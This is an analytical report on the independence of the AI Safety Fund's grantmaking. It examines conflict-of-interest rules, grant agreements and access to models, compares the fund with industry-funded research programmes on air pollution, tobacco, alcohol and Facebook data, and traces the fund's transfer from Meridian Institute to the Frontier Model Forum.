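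But the companies don't seem to have dictated the lists. The biosecurity list also includes work by the research organisation RAND and by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One of the think tank's papers recommends risk assessments over evaluations for biological AI tools, although the fund's main purpose was to pay for evaluations. Meridian also welcomed other relevant topics in each field.

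### The conflict-of-interest policy

Meridian Prime's calls linked to the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and template grant agreement, which were probably the fund's two most important protections for grantees. No public copy of either document has been found, so their terms cannot be checked.

Meridian presented the policy in its calls as a condition of eligibility, so it applied to applicants. It may also have applied to reviewers, but Meridian didn't say so. A rule for applicants might exclude a researcher who works part-time for one of the funders. It wouldn't stop an employee of that funder from judging a proposal to attack the funder's model, which is the more serious danger for a critic.

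Even a conflict-of-interest policy that covered reviewers could miss a company expert who marks down a proposal that is awkward for their employer. Open Philanthropy, for example, defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived clash between a person's private interests and their official duties. The expert may gain nothing personally, because the benefit goes to the employer. The usual ban on funding one's own organisation wouldn't help either, since the grants went to outside researchers.

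The AISF needed a rule barring anyone from judging a proposal to test their employer's model or a direct competitor's. The rule should include competitors because an expert may be too generous to a project that could embarrass a rival. Applied strictly, it would have left the companies' experts with very few proposals to judge, because most projects had to study frontier models and the four companies made many of them. The experts could still have answered Meridian's technical questions without scoring proposals.

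### The advisory committee

In their announcement, as published by OpenAI, the companies promised Meridian an advisory committee that would include experts from AI companies. No public document names any of its members or shows whether they saw individual proposals. The only specific task the Frontier Model Forum mentioned for the committee was advising on how to share funded work.

It isn't clear how long the committee existed. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't mention it in its current description of the fund. The committee may have met regularly in private or done very little. An earlier account of the FMF's governance included plans for a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field, but the current version does not.

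Another funder's experience suggests that "advisory" needs a written definition. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which pays the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grants to businesses, asks a panel of outside organisations for opinions on proposed grants. These opinions aren't binding, according to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. But SFC had previously told SFF's speculators and recommenders that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake, which he attributed to confusion inside the company.

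If SFC's own staff could misunderstand their panel's powers, AISF applicants had little chance of working out the powers of a committee that would "support" Meridian. SFC also explains who sees its panel's answers, whereas AISF applicants had no comparable information. At SFC, speculators and recommenders typically get a count of positive and negative opinions, while staff and funders can read each organisation's response.

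The companies' role has been much clearer since the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over the AI Safety Fund, because the FMF's directors are their employees. The six directors listed in its annual report work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four hold policy or external affairs jobs. Amazon and Meta were not among the fund's original funders, but they now help oversee the association that manages it. The FMF awarded the second round of grants in November 2025 and has not disclosed whether its directors approved the list.

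### What a grant agreement can control

The missing grant agreement would show what the administrator could do after an award. Such contracts can give a funder a lot of control without mentioning research findings. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, publishes its *Standard Grant Agreement*. Under it, grantees can't change their project without written consent, and they may not unreasonably refuse if ARIA wants to change the project or the size of the grant.

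A public agency has good reasons to want its money spent as planned, but requiring the administrator's consent to changes in the research would be riskier in a fund for testing AI companies' products. Suppose a team is measuring whether a model can write phishing emails and discovers that it can also break into the computers it runs on. The team would want to investigate, but the administrator could refuse consent and tell it to finish the phishing study.

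Academic papers often state that their funders did not interfere in this way. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, acknowledges support from a foundation and the MIT Media Lab, and discloses that its author co-founded SecureBio and used to work with Anthropic on evaluations. It states that the funders had no role in the study's design, data, analysis or manuscript, or in the decision to publish. An AISF agreement could have guaranteed every grantee the right to make such a statement truthfully, but there is no way to know whether it did.

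Meridian Prime preferred open-source licences, which make it hard for a funder to keep a finished tool to itself. Publication is more complicated when the results could help an attacker. Meridian Prime required a plan for handling sensitive discoveries, including unexpected ones, but whoever decides which discoveries are too sensitive to publish can delay a paper with or without good reason.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and Sentinel Bio left this decision to an independent board for their laboratory study. The FMF did not name anyone to review Nemesys Insights' prompts about bacterial threats. It still listed those prompts as forthcoming in its annual report six months later.

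There is no sign that a company used the review to hide a bad result, and prompts about biological attacks deserve caution. A good contract would still separate dangerous information from embarrassing information. For example, it would let reviewers remove a laboratory protocol but not block publication of how often each company's model had supplied one.

### Access to models

Most AISF projects didn't need any favours from the companies, because the fund largely limited them to deployed models. A researcher who tests a public model can pay for an account like any other customer, so she doesn't depend on early access that the developer could withdraw to punish her.

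Grantees can also lose public access. A company can close a customer's account for misuse, and a red team's hundreds of questions about pathogens look a lot like misuse. The fund could have asked its four corporate backers to promise in writing to leave its grantees' accounts open, but the calls mention no such promise.

The limit to public models also reduced what the research could achieve. Grantees couldn't study a model until the company had decided to release it, so their findings came too late to affect that decision. They also couldn't study systems that a company was using only in-house. Public models usually come with filters, so when one refuses to answer, an outsider may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the reply. The developer can switch the filter off and check.

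Researchers who want to influence a model's release generally have to work with its developer, which can refuse to work with them again. The AISF's limit kept its grantees away from the models where their work might have mattered most, and so protected them from this pressure.

### Disclosure at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes much smaller grants, relied more on disclosure than on excluding people. A draft of its *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, posted online for comment, divided conflicts into three groups. Fund members had to disclose the first group to their colleagues and, if the grant went ahead, the second group to the public. Only conflicts in the third group prevented a grant or required a member to abstain from voting on it.

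Members had to step aside if the applicant was a close relative, or someone they were dating or had dated within the past year. Members who shared a house with an applicant could take part if they disclosed it publicly. Those who were close friends with an applicant, or had worked with them on a project with at least $10,000 at stake, had to disclose this but could vote. Ordinary friendships did not need to be disclosed. A separate draft policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism was stricter about members' own organisations, barring members from proposing or deciding grants to a current employer or one they had left within the past 12 months.

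The draft's defenders argued that excluding more members from grant decisions would be impractical. The fund's members were part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant. Often only one or two of them understood a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they stepped aside, the grant would probably fail because nobody else could argue for it. One critic replied that an excluded member could still give colleagues information, and that the others would then have to examine the grant more carefully. The defenders answered that, in their experience, people who step aside stop arguing for the grant.

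The defenders' argument is fairly persuasive for a grant of $38,000, the fund's average in 2023–24, but much less so for the AISF, whose second-round awards averaged about $470,000 and took ten months. Meridian could have paid an unconnected expert to spend several days on each shortlisted proposal for a small fraction of the grant. The AISF also didn't publish its evaluators' names, so outsiders couldn't use disclosure to judge its decisions.

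The Long-Term Future Fund mostly needed to stop members from favouring their friends, but AISF applicants also had reason to fear hostility from companies they had criticised. The draft covered hostility only through non-binding factors, such as a past dispute or competition between a member's project and the applicant's employer. The Centre's policy let members speak against a grant to their own organisation, because doing so was unlikely to be favouritism. Rules copied from either document would have left critics of the AI companies with little protection.

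### Influence without instructions

An administrator can't prevent a researcher who hopes for another grant, a job or early access to a model from softening her criticism. She might choose a milder title, leave out an unflattering comparison or test a different company's product. The funder hasn't done anything, so the administrator has no instruction to refuse or vote to overturn.

The AISF itself can't offer grantees much more money. The Frontier Model Forum gave the fund's size as $12 million in its annual report, and the two rounds used about $9.2 million. That leaves at most $2.8 million before administrative costs, or about six awards of the second round's average size. But SecureBio and Nemesys each won grants in both rounds, so researchers have some reason to think about the next round.

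The funders also support research outside the AISF. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) discloses that, as of July 2022, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models received money from Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation, all of which later supported the AISF. According to the disclosure, the money wasn't directly related to the report. The AISF's administrator has no power over such ties, though readers can take them into account.

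Nemesys had a second connection to the industry because it tested a model for Amazon, an FMF member. The firm selected 120 questions on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, leaving out any that appeared word for word in an existing benchmark. Three specialists then scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety.

 

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for critical biological risk.

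Those results were unflattering, but the FMF still awarded Nemesys its second AISF grant four months after they came out. This is some evidence that a single bad result doesn't end a researcher's prospects. It can't show whether Nemesys, or anyone else, has ever held back a harsher conclusion.

Several funders with different interests may put less pressure on a researcher than a single funder does. Suppose four AI companies run separate programmes and she has a 20% chance of winning $500,000 from each, so her expected funding is $400,000. If she publishes a damaging result about one company and it halves her chances there, her expected funding falls by $50,000. If the other three are pleased and each raises her chances to 24%, it rises by $60,000, for a net gain of $10,000.

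The reply fails if the companies all react the same way. A finding that all frontier models help amateurs make weapons, or that the whole industry needs stricter regulation, could annoy all four. If each company then halved her chances of funding, she would lose $200,000 in expected funding.

Grantees' protection also depends on the funders making separate decisions, which a pooled fund replaces with a single decision. If each of four companies in a pool could veto awards and would independently block one proposal in ten, together they would block about 34% of proposals (1 − 0.9⁴). Adding more funders with vetoes would then make grantees who criticize them less safe. A pool protects these grantees better when no company has a veto and some of the money comes from philanthropists who don't sell AI models.

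Having more funders mainly protects grantees' funding. A researcher who loses a grant from Google can apply to a foundation, but only Google can let her test a Google model before its release.

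## What older industry-funded programmes show about independence

The AISF has published too little about its contracts and decisions for outsiders to tell whether the companies influenced its grants. Four older programmes are better documented because of lawsuits, official inquiries and their own reports. In each, an intermediary stood between researchers and the industry whose products they studied: cars, cigarettes, alcoholic drinks or a social network.

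### Car makers and their regulator share a budget

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that funds research on air pollution, was created because car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't trust each other's science. In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum, who was HEI's president, recalled in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022) that the two sides then produced "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay for an independent body instead, and HEI opened in 1980.

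The Health Effects Institute (HEI) gets half of its core budget from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from industry. In 2000 the industry half came from 28 companies, according to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). If they split it equally, each paid about 1.8% of the core budget, so HEI could have survived losing any one of them. Losing the EPA, or all the companies at once, would have cut the core budget in half.

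The funders have influence at two points. They approve the members of HEI's board, and they join scientists and environmental groups in advising on topics for a plan that HEI renews every five years. The board appoints two committees without asking the funders. The research committee picks projects by open competition, and nobody who works for the EPA or the core industry funders can sit on it. A separate review committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the results. Separating the committees is useful because people who chose a project may not want to admit it went badly.

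Researchers can publish in journals before or after HEI's review, without HEI's input, according to *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), the National Academies' record of a workshop where Greenbaum spoke. They must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing. A researcher who wanted to please a funder would therefore have trouble leaving out an unwelcome result.

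Sponsors can still have a strong influence by advising on topics. Lisa Bero, who studies how companies shape research, told the same workshop that sponsors' research agendas rarely match the main questions in public health. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) gives her example of the gambling industry, which tends to pay for research on gamblers' psychology and genes. HEI has some protection against this because the regulator of its industry sponsors advises on the same plan.

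### Checking the Harvard Six Cities study

In the late 1990s HEI took on a project about fine-particle pollution that could have embarrassed either of its main funders. Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied on both studies when it set new national limits on fine particles in 1997.

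Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists wanted the original data so that others could check the findings. But the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis, and agreed to give the team HEI chose complete access to the data.

HEI set the rules before anyone knew the results. It committed to publishing all analyses and findings, and its board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. The board excluded people involved in the original studies but allowed some who had expressed public opinions on the new limits. Two panel members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. Their presence made it harder for critics to dismiss the result as the work of EPA supporters.

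Thirteen teams applied. The panel asked whether the best-qualified teams had campaigned over the limits, worked closely with the original researchers or helped write the EPA's review of the science. It recommended a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum on who owned the data and who could see it, and HEI wrote those terms into the contracts. The original researchers could comment on the findings but took no part in the reanalysis.

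Krewski's team audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It got 28% where Harvard had reported 26%, and 18% where the Cancer Society had reported 17%. The team then tested whether the link between particles and deaths persisted under other assumptions. It added factors such as physical activity and marital status, tested characteristics of the cities, and allowed for similarities between nearby cities. The link persisted, though it weakened when the team accounted for those similarities or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The Health Effects Institute published all of these results in July 2000.

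Car makers had reason to hope that HEI would not uphold the studies, since tighter limits on particles could lead to tighter rules for engines. HEI upheld them anyway, which is good evidence that the companies couldn't control what it published, but weaker evidence that it would publish something all its funders disliked. The EPA had based its new limits on these studies and was presumably relieved. Car makers may also have taken some comfort from the findings on sulphur dioxide, because that gas comes mostly from coal and other sulphur-rich fuels.

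Greenbaum, HEI's president, gave later examples of findings both for and against its funders' interests. In one experiment, researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on their hearts. Three other studies, covering about 101 million people in North America and Europe, linked even low levels of fine particles to poor health. He picked these examples himself, so they can't show how often HEI publishes results its funders would rather not see.

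### Two ways to get tobacco money

The Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) also had an independent-looking structure. The American tobacco companies Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded it in 1988 to sponsor "quality, objective research" on indoor air, including second-hand smoke. CIAR's pamphlet *Supported Studies* (1990) credits its board of scientific advisers with setting the research agenda and lists an associate dean of the Harvard School of Public Health among them.

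But the scientists judged only some of the projects. CIAR also had "special-reviewed" projects, which went to its board of directors, all tobacco executives. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero reports how the two kinds of project differed.

| | Peer-reviewed projects | Special-reviewed projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judged them | Scientific advisers | Tobacco executives |
| Money awarded, 1989–1993 | $11.2 million | $4.0 million |
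| Share of projects on second-hand smoke | About 30% | Almost two-thirds |

Scientists judged projects worth 74% of CIAR's total funding, but that figure doesn't show how much the executives controlled research on second-hand smoke, the subject that mattered most to them. If projects within each group cost about the same whatever their topic, special-reviewed projects received roughly 44% of CIAR's spending on second-hand smoke.

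Barnes and Bero (1996) compared the two groups in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest*. They found that the special-reviewed projects were more likely to deal with second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The industry was also more likely to use them to argue against smoking restrictions. Both groups involved the same companies and the same centre, so a general difference between tobacco money and other money can't explain the gap. The gap probably reflects who approved the projects, although the two groups also studied different subjects.

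The executives could benefit from this research even when its results were accurate. Most special-reviewed projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its health effects. A study might accurately record little smoke in a well-ventilated office, and a lobbyist could quote it in a hearing about bars. Six CIAR-funded researchers testified at government hearings, and everything they submitted supported the industry's view that second-hand smoke was harmless.

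Some of the research was also bad. One CIAR study concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data. In an earlier study by the same organisation, the researchers measured smoke in places chosen by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association.

Barnes and Bero thought the industry might be funding the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and draw attention to other indoor pollutants. Internal documents released later made this explanation more plausible. Tobacco companies had considered using CIAR as "a cover" to pay for a study meant to undermine an influential Japanese finding on smokers' spouses and lung cancer, though three of them ended up funding the study directly. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* (2022), a study of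 industry documents, concluded that the industry also used CIAR to undermine research linking second-hand smoke to asthma in poor city neighbourhoods.

Bero was not disinterested, since the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease had supported her work. But much of her evidence comes from the companies' own documents, which a legal settlement made public, so others can check it.

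According to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, many scientists defended taking tobacco money as long as it paid for peer-reviewed work and had no strings attached. They argued that it was a crucial source of support, especially for young researchers who struggled to win federal grants. Critics replied that even independent research could help the industry claim that the dangers of smoking were still in doubt. CIAR's record mostly supports the critics. A careful scientist could use CIAR's money to study household damp, report the results honestly, and still improve the reputation of a centre whose executives were choosing other projects for use against regulators.

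Peer review alone would not have fixed this, because reviewers usually judge whether a proposal can answer its question, and CIAR's problem was often the choice of question. Bero notes that studies have found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods, even though sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. She and Barnes examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the factors they tested, including the quality of an article's methods, only its authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether it would call second-hand smoke harmless.

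CIAR closed in 1998 under the settlement between the tobacco companies and the attorneys general of 46 US states. Two years later Philip Morris created a new research programme with outside reviewers, scientific advisers and an anonymous internal committee that approved the grants. Three of the six advisers had been connected with CIAR.

### Meetings before the alcohol money arrived

The alcohol industry's money went through a more respectable intermediary, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which collects private donations for the US government's medical research agency (NIH). The NIH planned a ten-year randomised trial of moderate drinking and heart disease, called MACH, that would cost about $100 million. Alcohol companies pledged at least $68 million of this to the foundation, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. On paper, the companies gave money to a charity,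 and government scientists decided who would run the trial.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NIH Staff Allowed Alcohol Industry to Bias Major Study* reports that scientists hoping to run the NIH's trial of moderate drinking met representatives of companies including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Heineken and Diageo in 2013 and 2014. The scientists told executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe," according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report*. They were asking the companies to fund the trial while telling them to expect a result that the companies would profit from. In 2015 the NIH chose the scientist who had led the meetings as the trial's lead investigator.

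Officials at the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of the NIH responsible for the trial, took part in these dealings. After reports in the *New York Times*, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, asked outside advisers to investigate. According to NIH (2018), they found that NIAAA staff had dealt early and often with the alcohol industry, including many people whose companies later donated. *Scientific American* reported that the lead scientists and agency employees had broken NIH rules by soliciting the money.

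The advisers also found that the competition for the grant had been compromised. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) quotes them as describing "significant process irregularities" in how officials developed the call for applications. A few employees had given particular researchers an advantage over others who might have wanted the work. The scientific case seemed to have been deliberately slanted, through the contacts, towards showing a benefit from drinking.

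Collins ended the trial in June 2018. By then it had spent more than $15 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Alcohol Industry Funds Government Study*. It had barely begun to collect data, and nobody had shown that the data were false. The advisers objected that people would have no good reason to believe the result, and even a flawless trial could not have changed that. Because of the secret meetings, the public lost a possible answer to a real medical question.

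The Washington Times (2018) reported that the advisers who investigated cleared the foundation of responsibility, and Healio (2018) quotes their finding that some NIAAA staff had hidden key facts from it. The foundation was honest but failed to protect the research, because the damage was done before it received the money and the people who knew didn't tell it. To prevent this, an administrator would have to ask both funders and applicants about their earlier contacts with each other. Asking matters most in a round like the AISF's first, where somebody drew up a list of researchers to invite.

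### Facebook's data and the foundations' money

Social Science One, a commission of academics, took no company money. In 2018 Facebook agreed to let outside researchers use its data to study social media's effects on democracy. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, organised the peer review and managed the grants. Eight foundations, including Hewlett, Knight and Charles Koch, paid for the research, according to the council's *Social Data Initiative Update* (2019).

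Facebook could comment on the research questions, but the commission made the decision. Gary King, a political scientist who helped lead the commission, said this would stop Facebook from "only choosing the ones where they'll look good" (Social Science Space, *Facebook, SSRC Bravely Reinvigorate Research Collaboration*, 2018). An international group of reviewers then chose the first grantees, without Facebook's input, from proposals submitted by November 2018. The SSRC had named the grantees by early May 2019.

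This design would have prevented most of what went wrong at CIAR and in the MACH trial, but Facebook still held the data. The grantees were waiting mainly for a large dataset about the web links people had shared on the platform. Facebook had not delivered all of it by late August 2019, and the foundations recommended closing the project if it did not do so by 30 September.

Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, announced that the SSRC had paused all reviews, but promised to pay current grantees in full and not to ask for any money back, whether or not Facebook delivered the full data. Without that data, recently approved researchers would get their grants only if they could finish their projects with what Facebook had already provided. This was fair to the people who had already planned their year around a grant, but it couldn't save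 their original projects, because grant money can't buy data that only Facebook has.

There are two accounts of why the foundations left. In a joint statement in August, Social Science One and Facebook thanked them for their work over a "planned one year term" (Social Science One, 2019). In December, the commission's leaders and its European advisers wrote that the funders had begun to withdraw because Facebook had not provided even the first dataset (Social Science One, *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*, 2019). The December account is more convincing because it fits the September deadline, and the leaders and advisers had little to gain from admitting that their own project was in trouble.

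Facebook began sharing the data in February 2020, about two years after the launch. PYMNTS (2020) attributed the delay to privacy problems, which may well have been real, since the data recorded the activity of a great many users. Because Facebook was the sole owner of the data researchers needed, its caution could hold up their work even if it acted in good faith.

The Harvard and Cancer Society data were also private, but HEI had the owners' agreement to full access before it chose its team, and a signed memorandum before the analysis began. The SSRC chose grantees before the terms and technology of access were settled. An AI fund that wanted to support tests of unreleased models would also have to choose whether to make companies commit to access before it awards a grant, or let grantees find out afterwards whether they will get it.

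### What separates the four cases

| | HEI | CIAR | MACH trial | Social Science One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | The EPA and vehicle makers, half each | Tobacco companies | Mostly alcohol companies, through a foundation | Eight foundations |
| Who set the topics | HEI, with advice from funders and others | Scientific advisers and tobacco executives | NIAAA officials and researchers in touch with the industry | A commission, with Facebook's input |
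| Who chose the projects | A committee without funders' employees | Scientists for some, executives for others | The NIH, after helping favoured researchers | Outside reviewers |
| Industry contact before awards | Advice on a five-year plan | Executives judged some projects | Private meetings about the expected result | Comments on the questions |
| Who controlled the data | Original researchers, under a signed agreement in the Six Cities case | Varied by project | The trial ended too early for this to matter | Facebook |
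| Outcome | Still operating | Closed in 1998 | Ended in 2018 | Foundations withdrew; data came late |

Public involvement doesn't guarantee independence. It distinguishes HEI from CIAR, but the MACH trial also had a public agency, NIAAA, at its centre. NIAAA officials wanted the industry's money for a project they favoured, so they had no reason to resist the industry's influence. HEI's public funder regulated the industry and had often been its opponent. The safeguard seems to be a co-funder that would lose from a biased result and has the expertise to notice one. The AISF's philanthropic partners don't sell AI models, but none of them regulates the companies that do.

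Industry advises on topics in both the best and the worst case, so that advice alone doesn't rule out independence. HEI takes it openly, alongside advice from people with opposing interests, and leaves the choice of projects to others. CIAR's executives could pick the questions they wanted answered. A fund could easily keep a record of who proposed each subject, so that outsiders could see whether the companies' suggestions are chosen more often than other people's.

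The same is true of contact before an award. Researchers sometimes need to ask a company how its product works, and banning such contact would make some projects worse. The MACH scientists' meetings were harmful because they concerned money and the trial's likely result, and because rival applicants and the foundation didn't know what was said. If the NIH had published the presentations at the time, other scientists could have objected before it spent $15 million.

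At the workshop where Greenbaum spoke, Nicholas Chartres, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed that disclosing conflicts of interest helps people see possible influence but said it doesn't protect research from that influence. HEI requires disclosure and also bars funders' employees from the committee that selects projects. *HEI Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) covers reviewers, advisers and committee members as well as researchers, whereas the AISF's calls mention its own policy only as a condition for applicants.

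Social Science One shows that a company can influence research without funding it. Its funders had no stake in Facebook's reputation and its reviewers were independent, but Facebook could still stop the work by not releasing its data. Most AISF grantees avoid this problem by testing models that are already on the market.

### What four cases cannot prove

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened or, in one case, because the programme worked unusually well. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' papers, and journalists used freedom of information law to get the emails about the MACH trial. Most industry-funded programmes never face lawsuits or freedom of information requests. Many lesser-known programmes may have behaved well with few or no safeguards, and others may have hidden their interference.

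The cases also differ in too many ways to show which safeguard protected independence. Even if each of the four features (a public co-funder, independent topics, no private contact and secure access to data) were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and four programmes can cover at most four. HEI has most of these protections. Its separate review committee may matter more than the EPA's money, or the committee may work only because the EPA and the car makers are watching each other.

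Survival is a poor measure of independence too. CIAR closed because of a legal settlement and might otherwise have gone on for years. HEI has lasted for more than four decades, which shows that its funders find it useful. That may be because they trust its science, or partly because its slow, careful process suits companies that want regulation delayed.

HEI's pace is also the hardest part of its example for an AI fund to copy. Its board appointed the panel in June 1997, and the report came out 37 months later, in July 2000. The delay did not make the answer obsolete, because the Six Cities data concerned air that people had breathed years earlier. An AISF grantee has one year, and the model she is testing may be off the market before an equally careful review could finish.

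## How the AI Safety Fund passed from Meridian to the Frontier Model Forum

Meridian ran the AI Safety Fund for less than two years before closing in the summer of 2025 with a grant round unfinished. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers that had launched the fund, took over the money and awarded the grants for that round.

### Why Meridian closed

On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute announced that it would wind down, finishing or handing over its work before closing. It attributed its financial crisis to a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding climate for US non-profits. Its chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy changes had worsened an already difficult financial position, and that "we're out of runway". Meridian Prime's final tax return, which Siviq reproduces, also lists a loss of federal funding among the causes.

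Meridian laid off most of its staff, and the board put the general counsel, Laurie Ristino, in charge. She had to complete contracts, settle debts and find new hosts for projects while Meridian looked for temporary funding to pay for the closure. Meridian promised to move every organisation it sponsored to another sponsor, but to transfer its other initiatives only where this was feasible and helped its partners. The AISF was probably one of these other initiatives, because Meridian Prime seems to have run it as its own programme.

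The fund still had millions of dollars to give away. At the start of October 2024, Meridian Prime had $11.2 million in net assets, but donors had restricted all except $121,114, or about 1%. It could not properly spend money given for AI safety research on keeping the rest of Meridian open. But the people who managed the AISF presumably worked for the Institute, so the fund lost them.

### Dates and a discrepancy

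| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 and 31 January 2025 | Deadlines for the AISF's second-round proposals |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces its closure |
| 13 June 2025 | The FMF publishes its own email address for AISF questions |
| 31 August 2025 | Meridian closes, according to its later notice |
| November 2025 | The FMF awards the second-round grants |
| 11 December 2025 | The FMF names the 11 grantees |

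Meridian almost certainly announced its closure in May 2025, the month given in its own announcement and in a notice from the Lacuna Fund, another pooled fund it ran. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wrote in December 2025 that the announcement came in June, and its annual report and its page about the AI Safety Fund give the same month. The FMF may have confused the date of the announcement with the date it started its own work on the AI Safety Fund.

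Meridian Institute also closed earlier than planned. In May it expected to finish by the end of September, but its *Meridian Privacy Policy* gives 31 August as the date of full closure. According to the same notice, Meridian had arranged for its website to stay online, unchanged, for two more years.

The exact date of the AI Safety Fund's transfer is not public. In an undated notice, which survives on a copy of its home page at another web address, the fund said it would "soon transition to a new institutional home". The Frontier Model Forum was probably handling at least some of the fund's correspondence by 13 June, when it published an update on biosecurity grants that gave an address at its own domain for questions about the fund. The update described what the fund's grantees had produced but did not mention Meridian, the fund's administrator, or Meridian's imminent closure.

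### Who chose the second-round grantees

Meridian had the biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals for 112 days before it announced its closure. That was long enough to choose the winners, judging by the UK AI Security Institute, which planned to make final decisions on its Systemic Safety grants about seven weeks after the deadline. If Meridian had finished choosing by May, moving the money and preparing new contracts may have taken up most of the next six months. Otherwise, the FMF must have completed the review or organised a new one.

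The public statements fit either account. In the transition notice, the AI Safety Fund (AISF) promised that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would share "funding outcomes from the recent grant cycle", which could refer to decisions already made or still to come. The FMF wrote in its annual report that the AISF awarded the first round and that "the FMF awarded" the second. This shows who formally made the grants, but not who scored the proposals.

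The FMF made the final decision on the grants, even if it adopted a list that Meridian had drawn up. By November Meridian no longer existed and the FMF was managing the money, so every grant needed the FMF's approval, and it could have removed a project from the list on its own.

The calls from Meridian Prime mentioned evaluators, but neither Meridian nor the FMF has named them or said whether the same people judged proposals before and after the transfer. Any evaluators who were Meridian employees probably lost their jobs in the layoffs, though the FMF could have hired them for the remaining work. Outside experts could have continued under a new contract.

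### The transfer of money and contracts

Meridian Prime's final tax return records a transfer of $7.55 million to the FMF. The FMF's own return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq also reproduces, shows total assets of about $1 million at the end of that year. Its operating revenue in the following year was $3 million, so the transfer equalled about two and a half years of revenue at that level.

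Meridian Prime's net assets fell by $11.2 million, but the transfers listed in the return total only $8.17 million. Meridian Prime probably spent most of the remaining $3 million on grants and running costs before it closed, but the return is too incomplete to confirm this. The return reports no audit of the accounts and lists Cavanaugh, the former chair, as the person who keeps the books.

The restriction on the money should have continued to apply after the transfer, but it may have become harder to enforce. A charity that gives money to a business association has to monitor how the association spends it. Meridian Prime was closing, so it could not do this for long. A transfer agreement could have required the FMF to keep the money separate and report to the original funders, but no such agreement is public.

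The transfer also affected the AISF's philanthropic partners. By giving to a charity, private foundations avoided the extra checks required for a grant to a business association such as the FMF, but some of their money presumably reached the FMF through Meridian Prime. The foundations may have agreed to this and asked for reports, but they have not said so publicly. The FMF states that it does not engage in lobbying, which would have worried the foundations.

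Grantees also needed a new agreement. Second-round applicants had confirmed in advance that they could sign Meridian Prime's template, but Meridian Prime closed before they won their grants. The FMF has not published the agreement it used instead, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the same terms on publication or ownership of results.

First-round grantees already had contracts. Any whose projects were still running in the summer of 2025 needed someone to receive their reports and pay any remaining instalments. The FMF would have needed Meridian's records to do this properly, but Meridian Prime had lost access to its own accounting system. There is no public sign that a first-round grantee went unpaid, but the FMF has not said whether or how it took over those grants.

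### How the member companies control the FMF

The companies have controlled the FMF from the start. They announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* that they would establish its charter, governance and funding themselves.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company can join only if it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute to the forum's work. Each of the six members has one director on the board.

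Foundations such as Packard and McGovern therefore can't join or appoint anyone, although they helped pay for the AISF. The four companies that originally paid into it have four of the six board seats, so they could outvote Amazon and Meta if the board decides by simple majority. For a grantee, though, the lack of outside board members is a more serious problem than the balance between the companies.

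The companies can influence individual grants without voting on them, because their representatives oversee the executive director, Chris Meserole, and their membership fees fund the association. There is no public evidence that a director has intervened, and Meserole may choose grantees without consulting the board, but he would still know which companies his organisation depends on.

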